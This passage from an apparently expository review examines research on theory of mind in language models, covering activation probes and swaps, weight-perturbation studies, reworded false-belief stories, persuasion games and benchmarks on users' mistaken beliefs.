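Steele and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the activations at the colour words to predict whether each word came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality. The probe was 100% accurate in every layer from 1 to 28 of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. They kept related items together when splitting the data, and probes trained on shuffled labels scored near chance, so memorised items do not explain the result. In the same model, the value slot moved belief and reality answers almost equally (a transfer of 0.92).

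These results are compatible because an activation vector has thousands of directions, and the probe reads different ones from those that determine the colour in the answer. A perfect probe score is also easy to achieve. The model processes "Anna believes the cup is" before "blue", so attention can carry some information about those words to the colour's position within a single layer. The probe needs only that information, whether or not any later step uses it.

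Probe accuracy alone can mislead researchers about how a model keeps belief apart from reality. Editing the colour at the colour word changes both Anna's colour and the real one, and the model selects between them at a different word, which this probe did not test. A researcher who had only the 100% would naturally conclude that the model separates belief from reality at the colour word. Even a perfect protagonist probe on BigToM would therefore reveal little about how a model arrives at its answers. Low accuracy is no more reliable, since a probe at the wrong word may miss information that the model uses.

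The model may still use the decoded information. The router has to find the colour that belongs to Anna's belief, and a mark on the word "blue" would be a good address for that lookup. Steele and colleagues say only that the directions in the value slot do not do the selecting, and they allow that the router may be close to the pointer in a lookback. Researchers could test whether the model uses the mark by swapping the marks on "blue" and "red" while leaving the colours in place. If the model then answered that Anna thinks the cup is red, the mark would be part of the mechanism. If the answer stayed the same, the probe would have decoded a leftover of the preceding words.

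### Paintings, hypotheticals and yesterday

A cup that someone wrongly believes is green could also be green in a painting, or have been green yesterday. Formal semantics, the logical study of meaning, treats beliefs, pictures and the past differently because they support different inferences. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier instead proposed that they all open a "mental space" in which the same things can have different properties. The companion paper tests which view better describes language models.

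Each of its items gives an object one colour in reality and another in a different context, such as a painting, and ends by mentioning the object again. Steele and colleagues trained an eight-dimensional subspace on one type of context and applied it to others, including beliefs, hypothetical situations, paintings and the past. The models they tested have only about 3 billion parameters.

| Model | Transfer to other contexts | Range over three runs |
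|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.67–0.78 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.88–0.89 |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.71 | 0.66–0.74 |

The threshold for a shared mechanism, set in advance, was 0.7. All three averages passed it, two of them narrowly. Beliefs were not an exception, and transfer between beliefs and hypothetical or merely possible situations was slightly better than between most other types. Stated and inferred values also shared directions in contexts other than belief. In Qwen2.5-14B, transfer was 0.64 and 0.51 for paintings, and 0.33 and 0.86 for hypotheticals.

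The highest figure in the table is hard to interpret because it comes from Pythia-2.8B, the weakest model. Pythia failed the first preprint's test about who saw whom, mostly repeating the last colour, and performed at chance when asked about several contexts at once. It may be able to handle the swaps, which use simpler items. Still, if the weakest model shows the best transfer, the shared subspace may control which colour the model outputs without helping it much to keep contexts apart.

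If the transfer results hold up, the mechanism also handles paintings, so it is not specific to minds. It could still be part of theory of mind, which is an ability and does not by definition require dedicated machinery. Answering questions about Noor's milk requires keeping her belief apart from what is in the pitcher, and a general way of separating contexts could do that. Theory of mind also requires inferring a belief from what a person perceived and predicting what she will do, which understanding a painting does not. The two preprints explain these parts least. They show that answers depend on who saw what but do not locate the step responsible, and neither tests predictions of what Anna will do with the cup.

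One experiment in the companion paper gives a reason to doubt that the value slot could be used to predict actions. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule by which blue and green objects go to Anna, and red and brown ones to Ben. A subspace trained to change the reported colour did so every time but never changed who received the object. A subspace trained to change the recipient did so every time and also changed the reported colour in 32% of cases. Colour and recipient were less separate in Falcon3-3B, where the colour subspace changed the recipient in 49% of cases.

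No beliefs were involved, and there was only one rule. But if the same holds for beliefs, an edit could change a model's answer about what Noor thinks is in the pitcher to almond milk without changing its prediction that she will pour. Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use requires a single representation to guide both the answer and the prediction.

In the companion paper, Steele and colleagues also tried to steer the reported colour by adding the average difference between two sets of activations, much as contrastive addition does. This changed the answer in 48% of cases, but with 20 random vectors of the same size, the rate ranged from 16% to 58%. A single random vector is therefore a poor control. The result does not overturn the large gains in Llama-2-13B-chat, because those were on BigToM, a different task.

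### Can the search find a mechanism that isn't there?

Distributed alignment search adjusts its directions until the swaps have the desired effect, so success may depend more on the search than on how the model works. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove an extreme case of this problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If researchers may transform the activations with any reversible function before swapping, then under fairly weak assumptions they can match any network to any algorithm that solves the same task. Roughly, if every input produces a different activation vector, a complicated enough function can identify the input and then substitute whichever vector leads to the desired output.

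Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this with Pythia models whose weights were still random. The models could not complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", yet swaps through a flexible function agreed with the proposed algorithm 100% of the time. Agreement was low when the test sentences contained names that were not in training. They suggest restricting the search to linear functions if there is reason to think that the model represents the feature linearly.

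Steele and colleagues reply that their search is linear, that they report only effects beyond those of random subspaces, and that an artefact would not transfer between stated and inferred beliefs or produce two separate routers. They also point to the deletion experiment. The restriction to linear maps has some support, since nobody has found a pretrained large language model that represents such a variable non-linearly, according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). But a linear search can also succeed in an untrained network. When Geiger and colleagues searched for rotations in untrained networks, they failed in small ones but increasingly succeeded as the hidden layer grew far larger than the input. Random subspaces are also an easy standard to beat, because nobody has optimised them. Running the same search on a copy of Qwen with scrambled weights would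 be a stricter control.

A more specific objection came later. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a model that chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. Imagine adding a neuron that records the subject's gender, −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and connects to nothing. Let g be its value and n the model's position along the direction that controls the verb. If the search settles on the direction halfway between the two, swapping in a sentence about a woman for one about a man moves n as well:

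new n = n + ½(g_donor − g_original) = n + 1

The verb can now change from "is" to "are", as if the model used gender to choose it. The swap has connected a direction that only distinguishes inputs to one that only affects outputs. Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations and found such "parasite features" in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

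The routers could be parasites in this sense. The last token of a question surely carries some trace of whether the question was about Anna or the facts, and the search might have combined that trace with an unrelated direction that affects the answer. Deleting the router does not rule this out, because deleting the second direction would also disturb the answers. Even then, some direction at the question must select between the two colours in the story, because the swaps made the model report the item's own other colour and never the donor's. But it would be unclear whether questions about belief and reality normally act through that direction. Researchers could check this by swapping everything except the router. If the router is the normal route, the answer should stay the same.

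### One template family and one research group

Some results depend on the sample of items. Qwen2.5-7B met the researchers' accuracy requirements for both questions on only one of five sets of items, while the 14-billion-parameter version met them on all five. All the items are short sentences from a few templates, and neither preprint repeats the swaps on BigToM or any other published false-belief test. You and colleagues swapped activations in Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, which shows that such methods can be used on larger models.

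One control failed in the Qwen models. A router swap that only makes the model report the belief should change nothing when the question is already about the belief, but the swap disrupted some of these answers. Steele and colleagues attribute this to donor texts that produce slightly unnatural activations for such questions. The router swaps therefore seem to do something beyond selecting belief or reality, at least in Qwen. The test was uninformative in Mistral-7B, where 67% of the answers stayed the same, against 63% with a random subspace.

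No other group appears to have replicated the value slot or the routers. The nearest independent evidence comes from *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system of AI agents that designs and runs experiments on other models. In one example, the text says that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, and the question is either what James believes or where the match really is (New Jersey). In Pythia-1B, switching off one attention head lowered accuracy on belief questions from 86% to 34% and left accuracy on factual questions at 71%. Switching off three other heads lowered accuracy on factual questions from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on belief questions to 100%.

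This fits the idea that different parts of a model handle belief and reality. However, a model that just repeated the city in the prompt would also be right about James and wrong about the match, so the three heads may only retrieve facts learned in training. In the cup items, both colours are in the text, so the model has nothing to recall. Wang and colleagues' heads therefore may not correspond to the routers.

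## Perturbing the weights that theory-of-mind answers depend on

The edits described so far change a model's activations while it processes one text. Changing the weights instead affects every text the model processes from then on. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for the few weights that theory-of-mind answers depend on most, overwrote them to damage the models, and measured how far the scores fell. The final version appeared in a Nature partner journal in August 2025 as *How large language models encode theory-of-mind*, according to Stevens Institute of Technology, where two of the researchers work. The scores below come from the April preprint.

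### Finding the sensitive weights

If training has brought a model close to a minimum of its loss, moving a weight in either direction makes the loss rise. For a small change δ to weight w_i, the rise is about ½ H_ii δ², where H_ii measures how sharply the loss curves along that weight. Wu and colleagues estimate it from gradients:

H_ii ≈ average of (∂loss / ∂w_i)²

The researchers average over short stories they wrote for this purpose and compute the loss only on the final token, which is the answer. In each weight matrix, they mark the fraction κ of weights with the highest values.

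Overwriting all the marked weights lowered theory-of-mind scores but also made the models much worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation on C4, a large collection of web pages, and unmarked any weight that was also in the top fraction κ there. They set each weight that was still marked to the average of the unmarked weights in the same matrix. They tried 25 values of κ, up to 0.005%, and report the one that lowered each model's theory-of-mind score the most. For Llama-3-8B this was 0.003%, or roughly 200,000 weights before the exclusions.

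The exclusion step protects only the weights ranked highest for web text, so a weight just below the cutoff stays on the list even if it is useful for general language. The stories used to find the weights also include true-belief versions and sentences about where an object really is. The method therefore picks out weights that matter for completing this kind of story, whether or not a character holds a false belief.

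### How far the scores fell

Wu and colleagues tested eight Llama-3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, four Qwen models with 7 billion, two DeepSeek reasoning models of similar size, and Jamba-1.5-Mini, which has a different architecture. The test stories come from a 2024 study by Michal Kosinski. In some of them, a bag labelled "chocolate" contains popcorn, and Sam reads the label without looking inside. In others, someone moves an object while the main character is away. Wu and colleagues wrote stories in the same format to find the weights. In one, James leaves his keys in a drawer and Linda moves them to a cabinet while he is out. Each kind of story has three true-belief versions as controls.

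Leaving out Jamba, the average score across all versions fell from 57% to 46%. Overwriting the same number of random weights had virtually no effect. The published scores give these averages for the 14 models:

| Story | Version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected contents | False belief | 48.5% | 41.6% |
| | The label is correct | 76.3% | 65.1% |
| | Someone tells the character | 87.9% | 70.3% |
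| | The character can see inside | 57.5% | 42.1% |
| Unexpected transfer | False belief | 33.2% | 22.8% |
| | Nobody moves the object | 58.8% | 50.3% |
| | Someone tells the character | 66.0% | 47.8% |
| | The character sees the move | 29.8% | 24.5% |

False-belief scores fell by 9 points on average and true-belief scores by 13. The false-belief scores were lower to begin with, so both groups lost about a fifth of their starting value. Even on stories in which nobody moves the object, scores fell by 8 points.

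The loss was more selective in Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, which lost between 28 and 39 points on both false-belief tests, clearly more than on the controls. But these three models also had the largest increases in perplexity on Wikipedia text, from 16% to 21%. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a value of 6 is equivalent to choosing among six equally likely tokens.) In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose perplexity did not rise, the false-belief score for unexpected contents rose from 88% to 96%, while three of the true-belief scores fell by more than 20 points.

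Most of these models had little measurable ability to lose. If a model always names the same place, whether or not the character saw the object move, its scores on those two versions add up to 100%. None of the 14 models exceeded that total, even before the edit. Open-ended completions also allow other wrong answers, which could hide some sensitivity to what the character saw, but the scores provide no evidence of it.

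The comparison with random weights is also a weak test. Most of a network's billions of weights barely matter, so overwriting almost any set of sensitive weights would hurt performance more than overwriting a random set. Setting a weight to the average also changes a large weight more than a small one, and Wu and colleagues do not describe matching the two sets by weight magnitude. A fairer control would choose weights in the same way for a different task, such as arithmetic, and check whether overwriting them leaves false-belief scores unchanged.

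### Word position and attention

Wu and colleagues trace the damage to how a model represents word order. Attention alone does not account for order, so a model needs to encode each token's position. Most open models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of numbers in a token's query and key by an angle that grows with its position. The match between two tokens then depends on how far apart they are.

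Each pair of numbers has its own speed of rotation. If an attention head has d numbers per token, the angle for pair m at position p is

angle = p × b^(−2m/d)

where b is a large constant. The first pairs turn quickly from one token to the next, and later pairs turn slowly. In models with RoPE, the largest query and key values tend to concentrate at certain slow frequencies, and Wu and colleagues found the sensitive weights clustered around the same ones. In layer 2 of Llama-3-8B, both peak around pairs 39 and 40.

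That overlap may have little to do with theory of mind. The match between two tokens is the product of a query and a key, so the gradient for a query weight is larger where the keys are larger. Weights at the dominant frequency should therefore tend to appear sensitive for any task that relies on attention.

The second part of the account concerns attention sinks. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so when no token is relevant to a head, it places most of its attention on the first token of the text. In cases where this sink shifted, the edit had increased the average angle between the first token's key and the queries from 66.5° to 69.2°. More than 30% of the sinks in layer 10 shifted, although the researchers counted any change in attention above 0.01 as a shift. They argue that the attention taken from the first token goes to the wrong words and distorts the information the model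 takes from the story. In one head of Llama-3-8B, for instance, attention moved from words such as "the" and "of" to commas.

The published angles and lengths suggest that the perturbation also affects tokens other than the first. The average query–key product calculated from them drops from about 22 to 18 for the first token and rises from about −35 to −26 for the others. This calculation is rough because it combines averages, but it shows a larger change in the tokens that Wu and colleagues describe as hardly affected.

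The experiments show that the edit disturbs attention and lowers scores, but they don't establish that the first causes the second. One test would be to restore the first token's original keys and leave the edit's other effects in place. If the disturbed attention sinks cause the drop in scores, this should recover most of the lost accuracy.

Their other evidence is that no value of κ harmed Jamba, which does not use RoPE. Its average score rose slightly, from 61.8% to 63.4%. But Jamba also differs from the other 14 models in being built mostly from Mamba layers, which process text without attention, so we cannot tell from this one model which difference protected it.

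### What else the edit damages

Wu and colleagues report that the damage extended beyond theory-of-mind answers. They asked the models to repeat passages of 2 to 100 tokens, and the edited models usually did worse, especially on long passages. The researchers call this a test of contextual localisation, meaning how well the model can find things in its input. Their score is the share of input tokens that appear anywhere in the output. A model that repeated every word in the wrong order would still score 100%, so the score measures copying and gives little information about position.

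Most models also lost accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Losses were larger in business ethics, logical fallacies and moral scenarios, and smaller in global facts and high-school mathematics, where some models improved. Wu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the weights matter most for abilities close to theory of mind. However, a general loss of reading ability would produce the same pattern, because a model can often answer a short factual question from memory but must follow a description to answer a question about a moral scenario.

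To answer a question about James's keys, a model has to read the story, keep track of where each object is, understand the question and copy the right word. Damage to any of these steps lowers the theory-of-mind score. A lower score therefore shows that the answers depend on the overwritten weights in some way, but not that those weights have anything to do with beliefs.

Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, goes further, telling Stevens Institute of Technology that models use built-in patterns for tracking word positions "to form internal 'beliefs'". Models probably need word positions to answer theory-of-mind questions, but they also need them for nearly every other question about a text.

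### What would locate a component for theory of mind

An edit that damages false-belief answers but spares matched questions about physical change would be evidence for a specialised component. The story about James already includes such a question, because the model completes one sentence about where he will look for the keys and another about where they actually are. Kosinski's test stories have the same structure. Wu and colleagues publish a single score for each version of a story, but separate scores for the two sentences would show whether the edited models could still give the object's actual location.

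Even a clear difference between the two would not be enough, because false-belief questions are usually harder, and general damage tends to affect the hardest questions first. Researchers can address this by looking for a second edit with the opposite effect. They can also match the difficulty more closely with false photographs, which psychologists have used as a control since 1990. Someone photographs the keys in the drawer, Linda moves them, and the question is where they are in the photograph. The right answer is out of date, as in a false-belief story, but nobody holds a belief about it. The effect specific to beliefs is then

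(fall on beliefs − fall on photographs) after the targeted edit − the same difference after a control edit

The control edit matters because any damage to the model might affect one kind of question more than the other. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) shows how much such a control can change a conclusion, using GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, on a simple copying task. Switching off the five most important heads lowered performance more than nearly all of 1,000 random choices of heads (p = 0.001). But the gap between that loss and the loss on an unrelated arithmetic task was not clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078), and the evidence for a difference was weaker still in a larger repeat (p = 0.274). The model was also poor at arithmetic to begin with, which can make an edit look selective because a score near the floor cannot fall much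 further.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used better-matched material to test 20 open models. They borrowed a method used in brain imaging to find regions that are more active during false-belief stories than during stories about outdated photographs. They applied it to units, the individual numbers in each layer's output. They compared each unit's activity across the two kinds of story, selected the units with the most significant differences (at most 1% of all units), and set them to zero. As a control, they zeroed the same number of units with the smallest differences.

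Theory-of-mind accuracy fell in both cases. The estimated effect was 0.25 on the regression's scale, only 0.06 more than the control's. Near 50% accuracy, 0.25 corresponds to about 6 percentage points and 0.06 to about 1.5. Most of the drop therefore came from zeroing that many units, regardless of which ones. The extra effect was statistically credible when averaged over all models and story sets, but among the individual sets it appeared only for those about false beliefs and economic games.

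The researchers mainly wanted to know whether theory of mind shares mechanisms with understanding irony, hints and other indirect language. Accuracy on such tasks fell by a similar amount (0.30, which is 0.07 more than in the control), and they cite this as suggestive evidence that it does. But the same edits harmed entity tracking, where a model follows which object is in which box, about as much. Entity tracking involves no beliefs, although Prakash and colleagues found that models use a very similar ability to answer belief questions. The edits might therefore affect theory of mind and the understanding of indirect language only by impairing entity tracking.

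The photograph control gave the clearest negative result in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Sahin, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth. Sahin applied causal mediation to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, measuring how much of an input's effect on the answer passes through a given part of the model. A group of attention heads in the middle layers tracked whether an earlier representation still matched the world. These heads affected the answers whether the representation was a person's belief or a photograph. A separate group in later layers retrieved the word to output. Sahin concludes that the model probably reuses a general mechanism for detecting outdated representations.

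The head ablations by Wang and colleagues come closest to the pair of opposite effects. In Pythia-1B, switching off one head ruined answers about what James believes, and switching off three others ruined answers about the facts, much as deleting each of Steele and colleagues' routers affected only its own kind of question. Switching off random heads had little effect, and perplexity rose only from 7.96 to at most 8.23, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. Wang and colleagues also used a probe to identify the type of question and then amplified the matching heads. This raised accuracy by 15.3 points in a model with 410 million parameters, 8.8 points in Pythia-1B and 3.5 points in a model with 2.8 billion. Hints in the prompt added at most 3.1 points.

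The training history fits the simpler reading that one head copies from the text and the others recall facts. Pythia-1B was already good at reporting stated beliefs after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, when it had had little time to learn about minds. Only later could it give the correct fact despite James's false belief. Replacing "James believes" with "the poster says" would help to test this reading. If switching off the belief head damaged answers about the poster just as much, the head would be copying what the text attributes to any source.

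Wu and colleagues' method could also be made more specific by changing the text in its exclusion step. Researchers could replace the web pages with false-photograph stories about the same objects as the false-belief stories, and exclude every weight that matters for the photograph stories. If overwriting the remaining weights still lowered false-belief scores but not false-photograph scores, that would be much better evidence of weights specialised for beliefs.

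## How far surface cues explain the answers

A model that relies on surface cues should fail when researchers reword a story so that the cues point to the wrong answer. This test doesn't require access to the model's activations or weights.

The first such tests responded to Michal Kosinski, who reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5 did as well as nine-year-old children on false-belief tasks. He argued that anyone who accepts these tasks as tests of theory of mind should concede that the model has it. Wu and colleagues later used the stories from his tasks to measure the damage from their edits.

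### Sam and the transparent bag

In Kosinski's story about the bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", Sam reads the label but can't see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly completed the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate". Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered the story in four ways that each remove Sam's reason to expect chocolate. The table gives the probability of "chocolate" for two endings.

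| Version | "She believes that the bag is full of" | "She loves eating" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 82% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend she trusts told her it is popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |

The probability of "chocolate" more than halved for the second ending, so the transparent plastic had some effect on GPT-3.5's answers. In the first ending, the word "believes" may have made the mistaken answer more likely. Ullman originally reported "chocolate" as the more likely answer for the second ending too, but later found that an accidental double space had raised its probability to 53%.

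In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves too. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that John thinks the cat is in the basket. But when Ullman asked where Mark thinks the cat is, the model again answered "basket", with 99% probability, although Mark had moved the cat himself. It may have learned from Sally-Anne stories that everyone looks for things in their original place.

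Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average score. If a program gets 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably not learned to multiply, however many easy problems it solves. Natalie Shapira and colleagues tested models on a wider range of tasks and also found that the models failed on altered items. They named their 2024 paper after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's body language.

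### Right or wrong for other reasons

A wrong answer about the transparent bag does not necessarily mean the model lacks theory of mind. Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, point out that the model must also know what transparency implies. Keller and Eisenmann add that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. A written story can also mislead because readers assume a writer mentions things for a reason, so the label seems important even when Sam can see the popcorn. In a 2024 experiment by James Strachan and colleagues, people also did worse on the altered stories, though models did even worse. These objections apply less to the story about Mark, which has no transparent object and no label.

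Right answers can also be misleading. A company can train its model on published items that earlier versions failed, raising its scores without making its method more general. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" and recommend testing open models, which don't change after release. A model can also answer correctly from ordinary knowledge. If Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model might say that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually there.

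Hu and colleagues distinguish the claim that models give the same answers as people from the claim that they compute those answers in the same way. Kosinski's results support the first claim, and Ullman's count mainly against the second. Hu and colleagues also describe a stricter claim, that models use a theory of how mental states cause actions and work backward from actions to mental states, much as one does with Bayes' rule in BigToM's backward-belief questions. However, psychologists disagree about how people attribute mental states. Some propose that people imagine what they would decide in the other person's place, and others that people infer mental states directly from observable features. If the last proposal is even partly right, relying on cues would not in itself make a model's method unlike a person's.

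De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote a new story for each of Ullman's principles because newer models might have learned the existing items in training. They tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, including GPT-5 and Claude, and graded the models' explanations as well as their answers. These models were consistently more robust to changes in the stories and prompts. De Haan and colleagues think this is because the models find the right solution more reliably, not because they reason about minds in a new way. One new story per principle is a small test, but GPT-3.5's errors are a poor guide to how the reasoning models of 2025 perform.

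### Forty-one open models

The internal studies use open models, which are much less reliable. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open models from five families. In one story, David stores wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge, either while he watches or while he is out. The story ends with "David thinks the wine is in the" or with a sentence about where he looks for it. Each of the 12 scenarios has 16 versions. These also vary which place the story mentions first and which it mentions last, so the order of mention cannot reveal the answer.

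For each version, the researchers calculated

log odds = log P(start location) − log P(end location)

The log odds should be positive if David missed the move and negative if he saw it. The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts the log odds from what David saw, the wording of the ending and the order of mention. If leaving out what David saw made the predictions significantly worse, they counted the language model as sensitive to his knowledge.

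Fourteen of the 41 models passed this test, but a model can distinguish the two cases and still favour the garage in both. The best models chose the right place 74.5% of the time, and the average was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that failed the test may still be sensitive to the difference, because a small effect is hard to detect with 12 scenarios and a correction for 41 comparisons.

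Larger models did better, gaining about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning had a significant effect once the analysis accounted for size. The trend is loose, since OLMo 2 13B did best, ahead of a version with 32 billion parameters. In a separate test of seven larger models, all were sensitive to what the character knew, but the best, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, scored only 73.4%. Prakash and colleagues found lookbacks in this same model, which scored above 90% on their simpler stories.

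Trott and colleagues also used the models to test how much of people's performance could come from the statistics of language. In an earlier experiment, 613 people each completed one of the stories, and about 82.7% of their answers were right. The researchers predicted these answers from a model's log odds, then added whether the character saw the move as a second predictor. This substantially improved the predictions for every model, so the log odds did not capture everything that made people sensitive to the character's knowledge.

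The best model's log odds explained 26% of the variation in people's answers between stories. This probably understates the match, because 613 people were spread over 192 versions. Each version got only about three answers, and no model could predict the noise in such small samples. The unexplained variation might come from people's experience outside language, as Trott and colleagues suggest, or from the limitations of these particular models.

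Even a perfect match would show only that text contains enough information to learn the behaviour. A model could use that information to learn either a shallow rule or a way of tracking what characters know, so the match would not favour surface cues over belief tracking.

People chose the original location more often when the final sentence used "thinks" than when it described looking, as Kouwenhoven and colleagues found for language models. The effect in people was near the middle of the models' range, and it was stronger in larger models than in smaller ones. People and models both seem to respond to the hint of doubt in "thinks".

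### What a model learns first

If a model works out beliefs from events, it should learn to report the events before it learns to report the beliefs. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tested this on saved copies of OLMo 2 and Pythia models from different points in training. It used the same stories and added questions about the facts, such as where the wine was at the start and end, and who moved it.

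These scores on the belief questions are averages over all copies saved during the models' main training. Sums near 100% again suggest that a model ignores what the character saw.

| Model | Training text (tokens) | Ending | False belief | True belief | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 5 trillion | "thinks" | 67.5% | 50.3% | 117.8% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5 trillion | No "thinks" | 29.5% | 78.1% | 107.6% |
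| OLMo 2 7B | 3.9 trillion | "thinks" | 61.8% | 53.8% | 115.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.9 trillion | No "thinks" | 28.4% | 68.6% | 97.0% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.3 trillion | "thinks" | 39.9% | 60.2% | 100.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.3 trillion | No "thinks" | 28.8% | 68.1% | 96.9% |

Pythia 12B is almost as large as OLMo 2 13B but was trained on far less text, and its answers show no sign of depending on what David saw. The smallest OLMo 2 model, with 1 billion parameters, also stayed near chance despite 4 trillion tokens of training. Doing better than chance seems to require both a large model and a lot of training text.

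For OLMo 2 13B, adding the word "thinks" raised the false-belief score by 38 points and lowered the true-belief score by 28, so most of the word's effect is to shift answers towards the original location. Late in training, the model's accuracy suddenly rose on false-belief stories without "thinks" and fell on true-belief stories with it. A growing preference for the original location would produce both changes, so the improvement is weak evidence of a new ability.

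OLMo 2 13B's accuracy on questions about where the wine was and who moved it generally rose earlier than its accuracy on questions about beliefs, and ended up higher. We would expect this order if knowing what happened helps the model attribute beliefs, but the factual questions might just be easier to learn.

Two other results fit that account poorly. The model tended to say that Marta, not David, had put the wine in the garage. It also tended to answer that "Marta thinks" the wine is in the garage, although she had moved it to the fridge herself. This second tendency was stronger when David had missed the move, as if his false belief were partly hers. The model, one of the best in Trott and colleagues' sample, thus made much the same error as GPT-3.5 did about Mark and the cat. Rivière and colleagues suggest that the model may have several overlapping sensitivities instead of one unified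 ability.

### Acting on what someone knows

Predicting what someone thinks is also different from using that prediction. On BigToM, GPT-4 did worse at predicting what a character would do than what she believed. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) made the model a participant in a persuasion task. A persuader must convince a target to choose proposal A over B and C by revealing facts about the proposals. The target initially prefers C and lacks four of the nine relevant facts. It will choose A if it learns a particular two of those four, but B if it learns all four. The persuader therefore needs to know what the target values and what it already knows.

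In one condition the persuader could see this information, and in the other it had to ask for it. The first target was a program that answered questions truthfully but gave no information unless asked. Later experiments used people with assigned values as targets, and then people with their own values. The model was o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in April 2025.

| Target | o3, must ask | People, must ask | o3, can see | People, can see |
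|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

When o3 had to ask questions, it persuaded the program no more often than revealing facts at random would, which is about 7.5% of the time. It did ask questions, averaging 4.7 per game compared with 6.1 for human persuaders, but it revealed 5.3 facts while they revealed only 2.5. Revealing too much leads the program to choose B.

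Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 may associate mental states with behaviour without using them as causes in a plan. They acknowledge that weak multi-step planning, limited memory or the program's terse replies could also explain the failure. The human scores are another reason for caution, because people did no better when they could see the target's values and knowledge. Something else must have limited them, perhaps the difficulty of working out which facts to reveal.

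The model persuaded people much more easily than it persuaded the program. The researchers found that the program would have chosen A in only 2% of o3's conversations with the role-playing targets in the "must ask" condition. Real targets volunteered information and often accepted A when doing so did not leave them worse off. Persuading someone is therefore poor evidence of having worked out what they know. The samples in the last row are also small, and the 94% comes from only 18 games.

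*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for GPT-5. In its inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to the employee's expectations. GPT-5 earned about as much as human players. In rock-paper-scissors, it adjusted its reasoning to opponents of different sophistication and did better than human players. The prompts in these games list the earlier moves, whereas o3 had to ask for the information it was missing. Testing both models on both tasks would show whether the models or the need to ask explains the difference.

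Three older models earned more in the inspection game when prompted to predict the employer's move before choosing their own. GPT-4.1's average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8, and its predictions were better than chance. But DeepSeek's payoff rose from 18.0 to 25.1 with predictions at chance, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 14.2 to 22.4 with predictions below chance. Accurate predictions cannot explain the gains for those two models. Players who changed their choice more often generally earned more, so the prompt may have helped by making the models' choices less repetitive.

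### When the user is mistaken

The person with the false belief may be the user. The KaBLE benchmark, from Suzgun and colleagues' *Belief in the Machine* (2024), includes questions in which a user states a belief and asks the model to confirm that they hold it. Other questions ask the same about a third person, such as James or Mary. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) reports that models often fail to acknowledge the user's belief when it is false.

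A user might write, "I believe that the sun orbits the earth. Do I believe that the sun orbits the earth?" The right answer is yes, and the model doesn't have to infer it because the text states it. A model that says no may be answering whether the claim is true instead. Companies train chatbots to correct mistakes, which could encourage this error.

The error in KaBLE is the opposite of the one that "thinks" causes in stories, where models too readily assume that a character is wrong. There, what the model learned in training can conflict with what the user has written, and Wang and colleagues' question about James and the World Cup final creates a similar conflict. A story about wine in a garage doesn't, because the model has no prior knowledge of that wine to recall.

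*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* varies the belief verb in 18 ways and compares instructions that require, permit or forbid fact-checking. If a model that failed answers correctly when fact-checking is forbidden, it had the user's belief available but was judging whether the belief was true instead of whether the user held it. Its failure on the KaBLE benchmark would then be weak evidence that it can't represent false beliefs.

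### Reasoning in writing

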